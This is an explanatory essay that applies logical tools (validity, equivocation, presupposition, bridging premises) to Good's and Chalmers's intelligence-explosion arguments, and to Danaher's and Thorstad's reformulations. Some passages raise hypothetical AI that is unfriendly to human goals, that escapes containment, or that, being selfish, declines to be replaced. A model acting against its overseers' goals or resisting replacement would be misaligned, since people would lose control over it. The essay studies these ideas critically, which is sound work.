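# Checking singularity arguments for shifts of meaning in their premises

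## The intelligence explosion argument, equivocation and presupposition

The intelligence explosion argument begins by supposing that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Because designing machines takes intelligence, this machine would be better at it than its makers were, and could design a machine more intelligent still. That machine could do the same, and after enough rounds machine intelligence would be far above the human level. This might happen quickly. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence that occurs because each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. Many writers call it the technological singularity when it leads to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most capable humans in nearly every domain of interest.

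The intelligence explosion argument uses "intelligent" to describe the human designers, the first machine they build and the last machines in the series. Critics have asked whether this word, and others such as "self-improvement" and "explosion", keep the same meaning throughout. A premise that is true in one sense of a word may not support a conclusion that relies on another. Readers can check for such shifts using a few ideas from logic and the philosophy of language, without taking a view on how soon advanced AI will arrive.

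### Good's argument and its later versions

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965. It takes up only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, most of which is about how brains might handle meaning and memory. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge (1993) includes this condition when quoting the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers (2010) leaves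 it out in *The Singularity*.

Good defines his machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity, so it follows that it beats them at designing machines. Someone who pictures a weaker machine, such as a program that outscores everyone on a reasoning test, needs a separate argument for that step.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and his 1993 essay made superhuman intelligence its essential feature. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead extended exponential trends in several technologies to predict a singularity before the middle of this century, as Bostrom (2009) reports. The philosopher David Chalmers then set out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, and Bostrom (2014) reprinted Good's passage at the start of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of superhuman intelligence.

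*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with proposing that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. This changes Good's wording. His passage is about machines that design better machines, and a machine can design a successor without changing itself.

The worry about meaning extends beyond sceptics. Chalmers's paper drew more than twenty commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, including one from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who believes that the singularity is near. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the first batch, Hutter nonetheless thought that a better definition of intelligence was needed to clarify the phrase "intelligence explosion".

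### Validity, soundness and equivocation

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so that the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false. A valid argument can have absurd premises. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold can travel in time, so every toaster can travel in time. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion.

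On the usual view among logicians, validity depends on form alone. Put letters in place of the toasters and what remains is: all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C. Every argument of that shape is valid, provided that B stands for the same thing both times. In ordinary language it may not. Equivocation is using a word in two senses within one argument, so that the premises seem to connect when they do not. Here is a homely case:

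1. Feathers are light.
2. Nothing light is dark.
3. So no feather is dark.

Both premises are true as a normal listener would take them, and any crow refutes the conclusion. The trouble is easy to find because everyone knows the two senses of "light". Where the senses lie closer together it helps to mark them with subscripts. Let light₁ mean "of little weight" and light₂ mean "pale in colour":

1. Feathers are light₁.
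2. Nothing light₂ is dark.
3. So no feather is dark.

We can now see that the premises have no term in common, just as "feathers are cheap" and "nothing pale is dark" have none. Giving "light" one meaning throughout fixes this but makes one of the premises false, as a list of all the combinations shows.

| Sense of "light" in each premise | "Feathers are light" | "Nothing light is dark" | Valid? |
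|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in both | True | False (soot) | Yes |
| Colour in both | False (crows) | True | Yes |
| Weight, then colour | True | True | No |
| Colour, then weight | False | False | No |

No row has two true premises and a valid form, so the argument isn't sound on any reading. It sounds plausible only as long as the listener switches from one reading to another. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stock example of the same error: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means a stopping point in the first premise and a purpose in the second.

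Philosophers also use subscripts in serious disputes. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls this the subscript gambit and applies it to free will. One party holds that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, the other that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers bars the word "freedom", labels the two definitions freedom₁ and freedom₂, and asks what the parties still disagree about. They may still disagree about which of the two moral responsibility requires, which is a real dispute with a clearer subject. If no disagreement remains, the original dispute was probably about the word.

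However, a subscript is only a label. *Ambiguity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), includes a caution that subscripts can hide the question of what they stand for. Writing "intelligence₁" and "intelligence₂" achieves nothing until someone defines each in plain words, which is the hard part for a word like "intelligence".

Words other than nouns can also shift in meaning, such as "necessarily". The same entry gives the example of Adam, who was a bachelor. All bachelors are necessarily unmarried, so it may seem that Adam was necessarily unmarried and could never have married. The general statement is true if it means that being a bachelor rules out being married, but false if it means that no bachelor could have married. Arguments about future machines use many words like "can", "could" and "will", which should be checked for the same kind of shift.

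The opposite mistake is to find two senses wherever a word is loose. "Uncle" covers a mother's brother and a father's brother, but it has one meaning that leaves the side of the family open. "Bald" has borderline cases, which makes it vague rather than ambiguous. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, warns that gratuitous claims of ambiguity lead to overly simple solutions. A charge of equivocation has to pass its own tests before it counts against an argument.

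An argument that uses a word in two senses can sometimes be repaired. Suppose a waiter reasons that a wine is sweet, that sweet wines spoil a steak, and that the customer should therefore order something else. He first uses "sweet" to mean that the label gives a high sugar content, and then to mean that the wine tastes sweet. He can make the argument valid by adding a bridging premise, a claim that links the two senses, which here is that wines with a lot of sugar taste sweet. But this premise is a claim about the world and needs its own support. That support is imperfect, since a very acidic wine can hold a fair amount of sugar and taste nearly dry. In the feathers example, the bridging premise would be that whatever weighs little is pale, which is false.

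### Presupposition

An argument also relies on what its premises presuppose, meaning what they take for granted without asserting. Particular words introduce these presuppositions. *Presupposition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), points out that anyone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals takes for granted, by using the word "stopped", that China used to stockpile them.

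The standard way to find a presupposition is to deny the sentence and see which commitments remain. A person who says "It's the knave that stole the tarts" is committed, among other things, to the claims that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. A person who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" is still committed to the first claim but not the second, which marks the first as a presupposition. It is wise to test the sentence as a question and inside an "if" clause as well, because denial alone can mislead. A speaker can also reject a presupposition along with the sentence, as in "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts, because there is no knave".

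Philosophers have long disagreed about sentences with false presuppositions, such as "The King of France is bald", which presupposes that France has a king. Bertrand Russell counted the sentence as false, while P. F. Strawson argued that it may be neither true nor false. The disagreement hardly matters for checking an argument, because on both accounts the sentence is not true, and an argument with a premise that is not true is not sound. Robert Stalnaker later moved the question from sentences to people, holding that a speaker presupposes what he expects his listeners to accept already. His account is useful for checking arguments because it directs attention to points that a proponent treats as common ground and a critic has never granted.

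Comparisons have presuppositions too. "B is more intelligent than A" presupposes a common scale that A and B are both on. The ordinary denial, "B is no more intelligent than A", presupposes the same scale.

The presupposition is harmless if the scale is a chess rating. Ratings are calculated from results, and the difference between two ratings can be used to forecast a score. A player rated 200 points higher should score about three quarters of the available game points. For cognition as a whole, the presupposition is contestable, because there is no agreed way to weight different skills. If B plays better chess and A translates better, which of them is ahead overall depends on how much each skill should count. Chalmers acknowledges that the singularity argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence, and on its being comparable between systems. He adopts a single measure as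 a simplifying assumption, and later tries to do without it.

"B is more intelligent than A" therefore has an equivocal presupposition, one that is acceptable on one reading of a key word and doubtful or false on another. This kind of equivocation is harder to notice than the one in the feathers example. A listener who accepts the sentence with chess in mind also accepts a scale of chess ability. If a later step needs a scale that covers everything, the listener can seem to have accepted that too, even though the speaker never asserted that such a scale exists and so never had to defend the claim.

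### The procedure

The check has five steps, and their order matters. A simple argument illustrates them. Program B has beaten program A in 90 of 100 chess games, so an enthusiast concludes that B is more intelligent and would therefore also be better at designing programs.

1. **Write out the premises.** (a) B is more intelligent than A. (b) The more intelligent of two programs is the better designer of programs. Conclusion: B is a better designer of programs than A. The form is valid if "more intelligent" means the same in both premises.

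2. **List the senses of each recurring word.** The phrase that recurs is "more intelligent". Let more intelligent₁ mean "rated higher at chess" and more intelligent₂ mean "ahead across cognition as a whole". The presuppositions belong on the list as well: the first sense presupposes a chess scale, and the second a scale for everything.

3. **Test every premise under each sense.** In the chess sense, (a) is true, as the 90 games show. But (b) is false, because a program can play superb chess and be unable to design anything. In the broad sense (b) is plausible. Now (a) has lost its evidence, since the games tested nothing except chess, and it also rests on the contestable scale.

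4. **Look for a bridging premise.** The enthusiast needs something like "a program rated higher at chess is ahead across cognition as a whole". Perhaps skill at chess goes with some other abilities in people. Even so, as Chalmers observes, correlations between abilities that hold among humans need not hold among artificial systems. The bridge would need evidence about programs.

5. **Judge what survives.** B plays better chess than A. Whether it designs better programs is an open question, which a test of program design could answer.

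If challenged at step 4, the enthusiast might insist that winning at chess simply is intelligence in the full sense. That would be a form of begging the question rather than equivocation, since "intelligence" would now have one meaning. The entry on fallacies illustrates this form with capital punishment. Someone who argues that an execution is wrong because it is murder assumes that "murder" is the right word, which the other side disputes.

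The verdict at step 5 applies only to the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one cannot reject a conclusion just by finding a flaw in an argument for it. B may turn out to be an excellent designer of programs, but the 90 games are no reason to expect it.

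## Write the argument out as numbered premises

Good's passage reads like a proof, but it skips several steps. As a list, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines".
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

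Line 1 is a definition, so it does not imply that such a machine will ever exist. Good made that claim separately, as a forecast. According to Chalmers, Good expected one by 2000.

### The missing steps in Good's passage

The phrase "even better" in line 3 does not specify what the new machines are better than. Lines 1 and 2 show that the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human, which suggests that it can design better machines than humans can. But an explosion requires a different claim, that the machine can design one better than itself.

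Suppose the best machine that humans can design would score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and a machine that scores 500 arrives from another planet. That machine might design machines that score up to 300. It would be a far better designer than any human, as the definition requires, but everything it designed would score lower than it does, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

Chalmers closes this gap by adding that humans designed the first machine. Its score then cannot be above 100, the best that humans can do. The machine can design something better than the best human design, so it can design something better than itself.

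The added clause raises new problems. Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but teams design machines. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still fall short of the thousands of people who built it together. Awret reports that the economist Robin Hanson made a related point in his commentary on Chalmers, that we should track collective achievements rather than the abilities of individual systems. The meaning of "designing" also matters. Artificial evolution, for instance, might let people produce a machine whose workings nobody designed. Because this takes computing time as well as thought, a machine that thinks better than we do may not be able to produce better machines than we can.

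The same step then has to work for the second machine, which must be a better designer than the first. If a "better" machine is one that surpasses its maker at every intellectual activity, this follows, because design is one of those activities. If "better" means more intelligent overall, the argument needs a further premise linking intelligence to design ability. Chalmers supplies one with his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The gains also must not shrink too quickly. Gains of 1, a half, a quarter and so on never add up to more than 2, so they would not leave human intelligence far behind.

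Good uses "better" differently in his earlier papers. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people teaching a machine about its own construction and asking it for a "far more economical and larger machine". A larger, more economical machine need not be more intelligent. He expected the "explosive" development to be in science, and defined it as progress far faster than any science had ever seen. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had asked only for a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. This version doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything, but it assumes from the start the ability that Good tries to derive from a definition in the 1965 passage.

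Between lines 3 and 4, "could" becomes "would", but a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

A parody shows that the argument's form isn't enough to establish its conclusion. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers recalls a teacher at a Berkeley discussion who noticed that the same reasoning applies to teaching. Suppose we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so this superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Defenders of Good's argument can answer that designing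 AI is different, but they then need evidence about AI design.

### Chalmers's numbered argument

Chalmers replaces the ultraintelligent machine with three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

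1. Equivalence premise: before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Extension premise: if there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Conclusion: before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

The argument is valid provided that "AI" means the same in premises 1 and 2 and "AI+" means the same in premises 2 and 3. The amplification premise rests on Good's reasoning and the proportionality thesis.

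"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods in the premises. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious. Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

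The time limits also keep the conclusion from being too weak. Hanson objected that superintelligence would arrive eventually anyway, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and cultural development adds to human intelligence. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. That reply depends on keeping the limits fixed. Someone who defends the premises on a scale of centuries and then draws conclusions about the next ten years has changed the meaning of "soon".

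### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources, and motivational ones, such as people deciding not to build AI+, governments forbidding it, or an AI+ not wanting a successor.

Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops a system from using a capacity it already has. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is nearly trivial. Suppose intelligence has an upper limit just above the human level, so that no system can design one far beyond it. That limit would make the amplification premise false, but it would not be a defeater.

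The phrase "absent defeaters" also covers the step from "could" to "would" in Good's passage. Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances.

Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred. If a shortage of chips halted progress, we could say either that the machines had the capacity to design successors but lacked the right circumstances, or that they never had the capacity. The first description is compatible with the argument, but the second makes one of its premises false. He thinks this makes little difference for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone checking the argument, because a defender who relabels every failure as a defeater ends up with the trivial conclusion.

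Because of the condition, the conclusion isn't a forecast. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself before any singularity, through disease, environmental destruction or weapons. Chalmers could accept this possibility without changing his argument. Writers who cite him as arguing that superintelligence will arrive within centuries have dropped the condition.

### The support for the first two premises

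Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is based on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Its premises are that (1) the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, (2) people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and (3) an emulation would be AI. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

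Critics have attacked each step. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a computational system of the usual kind. Penrose thinks the brain relies on special quantum processes, but engineers might be able to exploit those too. In 2012, Chalmers suggested that by the end of this century scientists could simulate individual brain cells well. He allowed a second century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

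The other argument is based on evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. People do have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because it may evolve on very few planets, and any beings who ask about it must live on one of them. They thought other evidence could partly rescue the argument, such as signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately from us. Chalmers nonetheless concluded that emulation should play the primary role and evolution a secondary one.

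A method of producing AI is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that if there is AI, it will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend this method, and that doing so will yield AI+. He says the last two steps follow immediately from the definition of "extendible".

The final step doesn't quite follow. The definition guarantees only more intelligent systems, whereas AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A method might take a system from the average human level to slightly above it and then produce no further improvement. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough here. That may be so, but it has to be enough to get from the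 level of the average human to beyond that of the most intelligent one, unless the first AI starts out higher.

### Whether emulation delivers the AI that can be extended

The emulation argument and the extendible-method argument may not be about the same kind of AI. Biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible. Chalmers observes that better sex would not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation matches the original brain more closely but is no more intelligent than it. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look easier to extend.

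Subscripts make the problem clearer. Let AI₁ be human-level AI produced by any method, and AI₂ be human-level AI produced by an extendible method. If "AI" means AI₁ throughout, emulation supports premise 1, but the argument for premise 2 covers only some cases. If it means AI₂ throughout, premise 2 is still supported, but emulation no longer supports premise 1. If "AI" means AI₁ in premise 1 and AI₂ in premise 2, both premises are supported, but the argument is no longer valid.

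Chalmers sees this difficulty and says that emulation alone will not be enough for AI+. He adds a bridging premise that if a non-extendible method produces AI first, it will soon lead to an extendible one. For example, emulated brains on fast hardware could work on the problem themselves, or researchers could modify the emulations and learn from them how thinking works. With this premise, his argument does not equivocate. A short retelling would equivocate if it left the premise out and used brain emulation to show that AI is possible, then the history of software upgrades to show that AI+ will follow.

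The bridging premise is plausible but not well supported. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers argues that brute-force emulation could succeed without much theoretical understanding of the brain. This makes emulation easier to achieve, but the people who achieve it may have little idea what to change. For "soon after" to hold, they would have to work that out within decades. Chalmers adds that if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it through learning or evolution, which may be right but doesn't establish when it would happen.

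A defender can avoid the bridge by starting from machine learning, the route AI companies are taking. This supports the extension premise, but the defender can no longer use emulation to argue for the equivalence premise, and the evidence for it has to come from the record of machine learning.

### The presuppositions Chalmers states

Chalmers explicitly states much of what his argument assumes. He assumes that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, and that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. An emulated brain running a thousand times faster than ours would therefore not count as AI+, however much work it did.

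Chalmers was less strict in 2012. He described a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He judged it many levels beyond us, and suggested that gains in speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. He was also content to let people stipulate whether gains in speed count as gains in intelligence. Either definition is reasonable, but it has to stay the same in every premise of an argument.

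Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is judged only by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. This sets aside John Searle and Ned Block's objection that an emulated brain might have no mind. An emulated brain whose outputs match a person's counts as equally intelligent, whether or not it understands anything.

Some commentators worried that AI would lack real understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if we equate intelligence with understanding. But equating them brings back the objection from Searle and Block, who deny that emulating a brain is enough for understanding. This version of the argument would therefore also need Chalmers's separate arguments against them.

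"Artificial" has a stipulated meaning too. Chalmers sets the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems, so AI+ could exist without any machine of the kind most readers have in mind.

### Other ways to divide the argument

Danaher (2012), in the blog post *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, found Chalmers's treatment too narrow and too complex to bring out why a singularity might threaten human survival. He proposed three theses instead:

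- Explosion: each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources.
- Unfriendliness: any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours, or to act against our goals.
- Inevitability: people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+.

Danaher treats each thesis as a point on a scale. The view that there will be AI+ but no explosion is just below the Explosion thesis. He gives AI+ a probability of about 0.75 and declines to give one for the explosion.

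His version brings out a possible shift between intelligence and power, where power is the capacity to act in the real world. He uses numbered labels to separate two senses of inevitability. In the first, people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+ that can achieve its goals. In the second, they cannot avoid creating one but may be able to contain it. Chalmers's numbered argument ends with AI++ and does not mention power or danger, so a reader would not find this shift there. The claim that the AI+ is unfriendly also needs its own support, such as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

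However, the Explosion thesis combines all three of Chalmers's premises, so readers can no longer see the mismatch between emulation and extendible methods. Under the thesis, each AI "will" create the next, with no condition about defeaters. The thesis also allows for "some limit" of unspecified height. If that limit were just above the human level, the thesis would be true but there would be no superintelligence.

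*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) divides the hypothesis differently, into three parts: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of self-improving machines; the claim that its growth will accelerate; and the claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad notes that Good's claim is most naturally read as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence, and he grants that concept for the sake of argument so that he can concentrate on growth. His version is therefore well suited to checking "explosion" for shifts of meaning, but poorly suited to checking "intelligence". It also requires more than Chalmers's conclusion, which could in principle come true through steady gains over several decades.

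A word can change meaning within an argument only if it appears more than once across the premises and the definitions they rely on. The table shows where the main words occur in each version, using the line numbers above for Good's passage.

| Word | Good | Chalmers | Danaher | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Lines 1 and 4 | Every premise, through the definitions of AI, AI+ and AI++ | All three theses, directly or through "AI+" | The quantity that grows |
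| Design, create | Lines 2 and 3 | Definition of a defeater; support for premise 3 | Explosion and Inevitability | Replaced by self-improvement |
| Self-improvement | Absent | Absent | Absent | The way intelligence grows |
| Could, capacity | Line 3 | Definition of a defeater; emulation argument | The stronger sense of Inevitability | Absent |
| Soon, before long | Absent | Every premise and the conclusion | Absent | Replaced by accelerating growth |
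| Explosion | Line 4 | Absent from the numbered lines | Explosion | Spelled out as accelerating growth |

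## Check whether “intelligence” keeps one meaning from premise to premise

"Intelligence" runs through every premise of Chalmers's argument, so it has more chances to change meaning than any other word. Writers on the singularity use it in at least four senses:

- Cognitive ability: how well an individual reasons, learns and remembers across many kinds of mental task. IQ tests try to measure this in people.
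- Goal success: how well an agent achieves goals across many environments.
- Design skill: how good a person or machine is at designing AI systems.
- Collective capability: what people can do together with their tools, records and institutions.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known definition of goal success in 2007. On their account, an agent is more intelligent the better it achieves goals across many different environments, and they expressed this as a formula:

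Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment μ is any computable process that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment with a K ten bits higher counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

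The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals in general. If a firm gives an engineer a laptop, a budget and a staff of fifty, she can achieve much more than before, but her cognitive ability is the same. Legg and Hutter's definition applies to any agent and doesn't specify what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the engineer's whole department, the definition measures collective capability. A writer can therefore shift from discussing one person's mind to discussing an organisation's achievements without changing the definition.

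Chalmers does not choose between these senses. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that without a proper definition, we cannot tell whether anybody would notice an intelligence explosion.

### The argument under each sense

If "intelligence" means cognitive ability throughout, the emulation argument gives the equivalence premise some support, since an accurate emulation of an average brain would reason and learn about as well as an average person. The amplification premise then becomes the weak one, because it relies on the proportionality thesis. A system could have a superb memory and reason quickly but still be mediocre at designing AI, as many clever people are.

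Legg and Hutter's definition weakens the amplification premise for a different reason. Their formula gives simple environments most of the weight, and designing AI is not a simple task. A system could therefore raise its score by improving at simple tasks without getting any better at designing its successor. Defining intelligence informally as success at achieving goals avoids these weights, but a system can succeed on average and still fail at a particular task, such as designing AI.

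The amplification premise is most plausible if "intelligence" means skill at designing AI, because the ability that grows is then the one used to build the next system. But an average person cannot design an AI system at all, so matching the average is trivial, and the extension premise has to cover the gap between no skill and more skill than the best researcher has. Emulating an average brain would not help with this, though emulating a leading AI researcher might. The conclusion is also narrower, since it predicts only that machines will be far better than people at designing AI and implies nothing about their ability in medicine, war or politics.

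If "intelligence" means collective capability, the equivalence premise becomes much harder to establish. Building an artificial system equal to the whole AI research community, including its laboratories and division of labour, is far more ambitious than emulating one brain. Once such a system existed, amplification would be fairly plausible, since research communities regularly improve on their earlier systems. A defender could make equivalence easier to establish by keeping an individual human as the baseline, but large organisations already far outdo any individual, so superintelligence in that sense has existed for centuries.

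Hanson's objection that superintelligence would arrive anyway relies largely on this collective sense. Chalmers reports Hanson's view that the intelligence of human communities has grown over the last 100,000 years by as much as separates a human from a mouse, and that similar growth will follow within centuries. Chalmers answers that Hanson gives no argument for such a speed-up, but Hutter recounts one that Hanson has offered elsewhere. The economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, so another jump of this kind could bring monthly or even weekly doubling. Whether or not this is a good forecast, it is about economies and doesn't support a claim about the mind of any single machine.

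A short retelling of the argument can use whichever sense of “intelligence” best supports each step. The word might mean cognitive ability in the premise that human-level AI is possible, design skill in the premise that each machine will build a better one, and success in achieving goals in the conclusion about what the last machine could do. Each step would look reasonable, but the argument would be invalid.

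### From one mind to a research community

Good's machine only has to outdo each person individually, but teams build machines, and outdoing a team can be much harder.

Suppose a laboratory's 1,000 researchers together complete 1,000 projects a year. The best of them completes five, and a machine completes six. The machine outperforms each researcher, but on its own it would take about 167 years to do what the laboratory does in one.

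Not all work divides up like this. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. So a large group can lose to one exceptional mind when the task is a single chain of thought. Most of the work of building AI systems can be divided, since people can design chips, collect data and run experiments at the same time.

The individual's dependence on a wider system is central to *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) by François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that the brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation rather than in our brains. He adds that the environment is currently the bottleneck.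 If he is right, a machine with a better "brain" would soon be limited by it too.

Chollet argues that people of extraordinary intelligence do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, who are fair counterexamples to that claim. But all three relied on other people's mathematics and observations, so we can't infer from their careers what a brilliant mind could do without a civilisation around it.

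Chollet's essay also shifts the meaning of "intelligence." He argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. In Aaronson's summary, the theorem is that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. This rules out intelligence that works on every possible problem, but defenders of the singularity argument need only a machine that does well on the kinds of problem our world contains. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post replying to Chollet, observes that a superintelligent machine would be as helpless as we are in a purely random universe, which doesn't matter because we don't live in one.

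### Running many copies

Chollet's point about civilisation still holds despite this objection, and the usual reply is that machines can work in large numbers too. Developers who have trained one system can run many copies of it. Chalmers notes that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers. Hutter also starts by assuming a society of interacting software agents that can collectively build the next generation.

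In the laboratory example, 200 copies of the machine would complete 1,200 projects a year and overtake the human staff. The argument then becomes:

1. People will build a machine that is better at AI research than any individual researcher.
2. Enough copies of it can run at once to outdo the community that built it.
3. A group that outdoes that community at AI research can build a better machine than the community did.
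4. So the copies can build a machine better than themselves.

This version compares one group with another, so it does not equivocate between individuals and groups. Premise 2 is a bridging premise, and there is some reason to accept it. People take decades to raise and educate, while developers can copy a finished system quickly. The copies would also inherit human libraries, software and laboratories, so they would not be at a disadvantage merely because much of our intelligence is in our civilisation.

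However, 200 copies of one system may achieve less than 200 different people, because the copies share the same blind spots. If half of their work duplicated the rest, they would complete only 600 projects and the human laboratory would stay ahead. The copies also need computer chips to run on and to carry out experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, extra researchers of any kind will spend their time waiting for results, which is Chollet's bottleneck again. The community that builds the machine will probably also be using its slightly weaker predecessors as tools, so the copies would have to outdo people and AI systems working together.

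Premise 2 is therefore a claim about costs, teamwork and experiments. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot establish it.

### Substituting one word throughout

Chalmers has two replies to readers who distrust the word "intelligence". One is that they can replace it throughout the argument with a word they prefer, as he does with "understanding". The premises then become that emulation and evolution give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, that extendible methods give reason to expect understanding beyond the human level, and that systems that understand more should be able to create systems that understand still more.

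Chalmers treats embodiment and culture in much the same way. If intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This also answers Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its situation, although Chalmers admits that this approach may take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

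Replacing "intelligence" throughout the argument with a term that has one meaning removes the equivocation, but it doesn't make the premises true. If the term is "skill at arithmetic", for example, machines already have "arithmetic++", because they are far beyond the human level. But human engineers, not earlier calculators, designed the better calculators, so Good's reasoning doesn't support the amplification premise on this reading.

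Reading "intelligence" as "understanding" makes the argument more plausible than reading it as "skill at arithmetic", since understanding how AI systems work clearly helps in designing them. But understanding poetry or other people may not help much, so someone who adopts this reading still has to show that a general increase in understanding brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that understand.

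### Replacing intelligence with two capacities

Chalmers's other defence is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". This responds to some critics, who hold that there are many ways to evaluate a mind and that none of them deserves that name. He uses two capacities instead. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H is any capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H.

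The restatement depends on two definitions, which can be put as follows:

- Let G′ be the highest level of G in any system that a given designer could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have and if, among the systems that descend from us in a line of rising G, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least as much.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.

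Suppose our G is 100 and we can create a system with a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times our G, so it can create a system with at least 1.1 times 110, which is 121. The next can reach 133. After 49 such steps, G is more than 100 times our level, assuming ratios on this scale are meaningful. If G loosely tracks H, then H will pass any level we choose as G keeps rising. As before, the conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters.

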